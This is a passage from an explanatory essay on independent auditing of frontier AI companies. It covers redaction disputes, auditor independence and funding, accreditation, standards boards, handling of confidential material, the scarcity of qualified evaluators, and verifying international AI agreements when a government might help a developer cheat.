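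Chiodo also thinks that a developer who reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, because even an honest company shouldn't publish instructions for making a weapon. Edwards objects more narrowly that companies will redact for political and commercial reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes arbitration for disputes over redactions, which would at least take the final decision away from the company.

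### Who pays, and who audits the auditors?

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please the company, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the company may offer it another contract next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that competition for such contracts can turn audits into rubber stamps, and cites financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay below that. An auditor that split its work equally among the six companies in the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

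The paper suggests other ways to pay for audits, including through insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate answers, because they pay when things go wrong. But they would care less about reviews of ethical issues that don't lead to claims, and they can't sensibly price a catastrophe that has never happened. A levy seems better suited to rare disasters and ethical questions. A 0.2% levy on a company with $500 million in revenue would raise $1 million, roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit. There is little evidence yet on how well any of these options work, and the paper recommends further research instead of choosing one.

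Other safeguards concern the auditors. A cooling-off period requires people who leave an AI company to wait before auditing it, and auditors to wait before taking a job there. Long waits would exclude many of the few people who understand the technology, so the paper suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks while someone more independent leads the audit. It also proposes banning lead auditors from holding shares in the company and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings may also help, since research on financial auditing has found that this improves results.

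*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for an accreditation programme, with a basic qualification and specialist ones in subjects such as biosecurity. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal, and would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. One of its most useful powers would be to give a second team the same access and compare the two conclusions. If competent teams often disagree about the same company, readers would have little reason to trust either team's conclusion.

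Avani Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining even the basics, including who is qualified to do them, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers could still mistake a good report for approval of the whole system.

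Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out competitors. Her criticism that the accord doesn't define an auditor still holds, because anyone can check it against the text. Her remedies deserve more caution, because accreditation tends to favour firms that already know how to get accredited, and she acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the skills the work requires.

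*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. If the law requires checks only for race and gender bias in a few tools, even an independent, well-qualified auditor can do these checks perfectly without examining whether a tool rejects qualified disabled applicants.

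Manheim and colleagues think that fixed standards will always be out of date. Within about a year, ChatGPT moved from a text-only model to a newer one that could also work with images, so a standard written for the original product would have missed much of what the later one could do. They propose a permanent, independent audit standards board that would keep revising how auditors should work. The board would have auditors examine how a company builds a system as well as the finished product, because tampering with the training data may leave no visible trace in the model.

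The board would also promote a culture in which staff can stop unsafe work. Aviation regulators already ask employees how important safety is in their jobs, and crewed spaceflight programmes have given lower-level staff more power to veto decisions. Both practices would give an auditor evidence that a policy document can't provide. But a survey is easy to influence if employees think their manager will see the answers.

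Companies can gain too much influence over a standards board. Manheim and colleagues note that this has happened in other industries, and the experts an AI board needs often work for AI companies or hope to. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on its oversight body. These members may be harder to influence, but they will depend on experts to explain what they are voting on. Frequent revisions to the standards also make it harder to compare audits from year to year, so the board would have to keep some tests unchanged.

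### Secrets, money and staff

Other industries have found ways to let outsiders read secrets. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", people who see confidential files but take no part in decisions where they could misuse the information. An AI company can lend auditors monitored laptops, keep the most sensitive files on its own premises, or divide them among several auditors so that nobody sees everything. Dividing the files makes it easy to miss a contradiction between two documents, because different people may read them.

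Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for the largest companies. An AAL-2 audit of each of the six companies in the accord would cost about $6 million or a little more, though the paper calls its estimates very uncertain. But a start-up might cancel a product because it can't afford even an AAL-1 audit. Desai also wants standards that smaller firms can meet.

Qualified people are much scarcer. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January that specialist organisations and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. If Apollo hasn't grown since then, its six-person team at OpenAI is at least 30% of its workforce.

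Chiodo wants an audit team to have the same roles as the development team, because a team can't properly audit a job that none of its members understands. This would be very hard with a few hundred people, many of whom could work for the developers instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics, including graduate students, to do part of the work. Large firms can also supply people quickly. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Large firms often sell other services, so they would need to keep their auditors strictly separate from their consultants.

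Auditors may also avoid the companies that most need checking. A critical report could lower a developer's share price, and the developer could sue a nonprofit auditor that has far less money. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. Legislators would have to word this protection carefully, because if neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a failure, the people harmed have nobody to sue.

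### When a government may help to falsify the record

If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI, the government responsible for policing a developer might help it cheat. It could order a cloud provider to change its bills, have a regulator confirm a false date and threaten anyone who talked. Comparing the developer's file with outside records would then be of little use, because one government could control all of them. The other country would need evidence that its rival can't rewrite, such as fingerprints it already holds or readings from its own equipment. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that countries may eventually need AAL-4 for this, with short-notice inspections, hardware samples that engineers can take apart, and several audit teams that don't rely on the same tools or people. It also proposes data diodes, devices that let a small, agreed amount of information out of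 a data centre and no commands in. But inspectors could also spy, so a government has good reasons to limit what they see, and it could use those reasons as cover for cheating. Inspections also face legal obstacles, since China requires companies to store "important data" in the country and get approval before sending it abroad, and the United States restricts some foreign access to AI technology. Even perfect inspections of every declared data centre would not detect cheating at one the government had kept secret.
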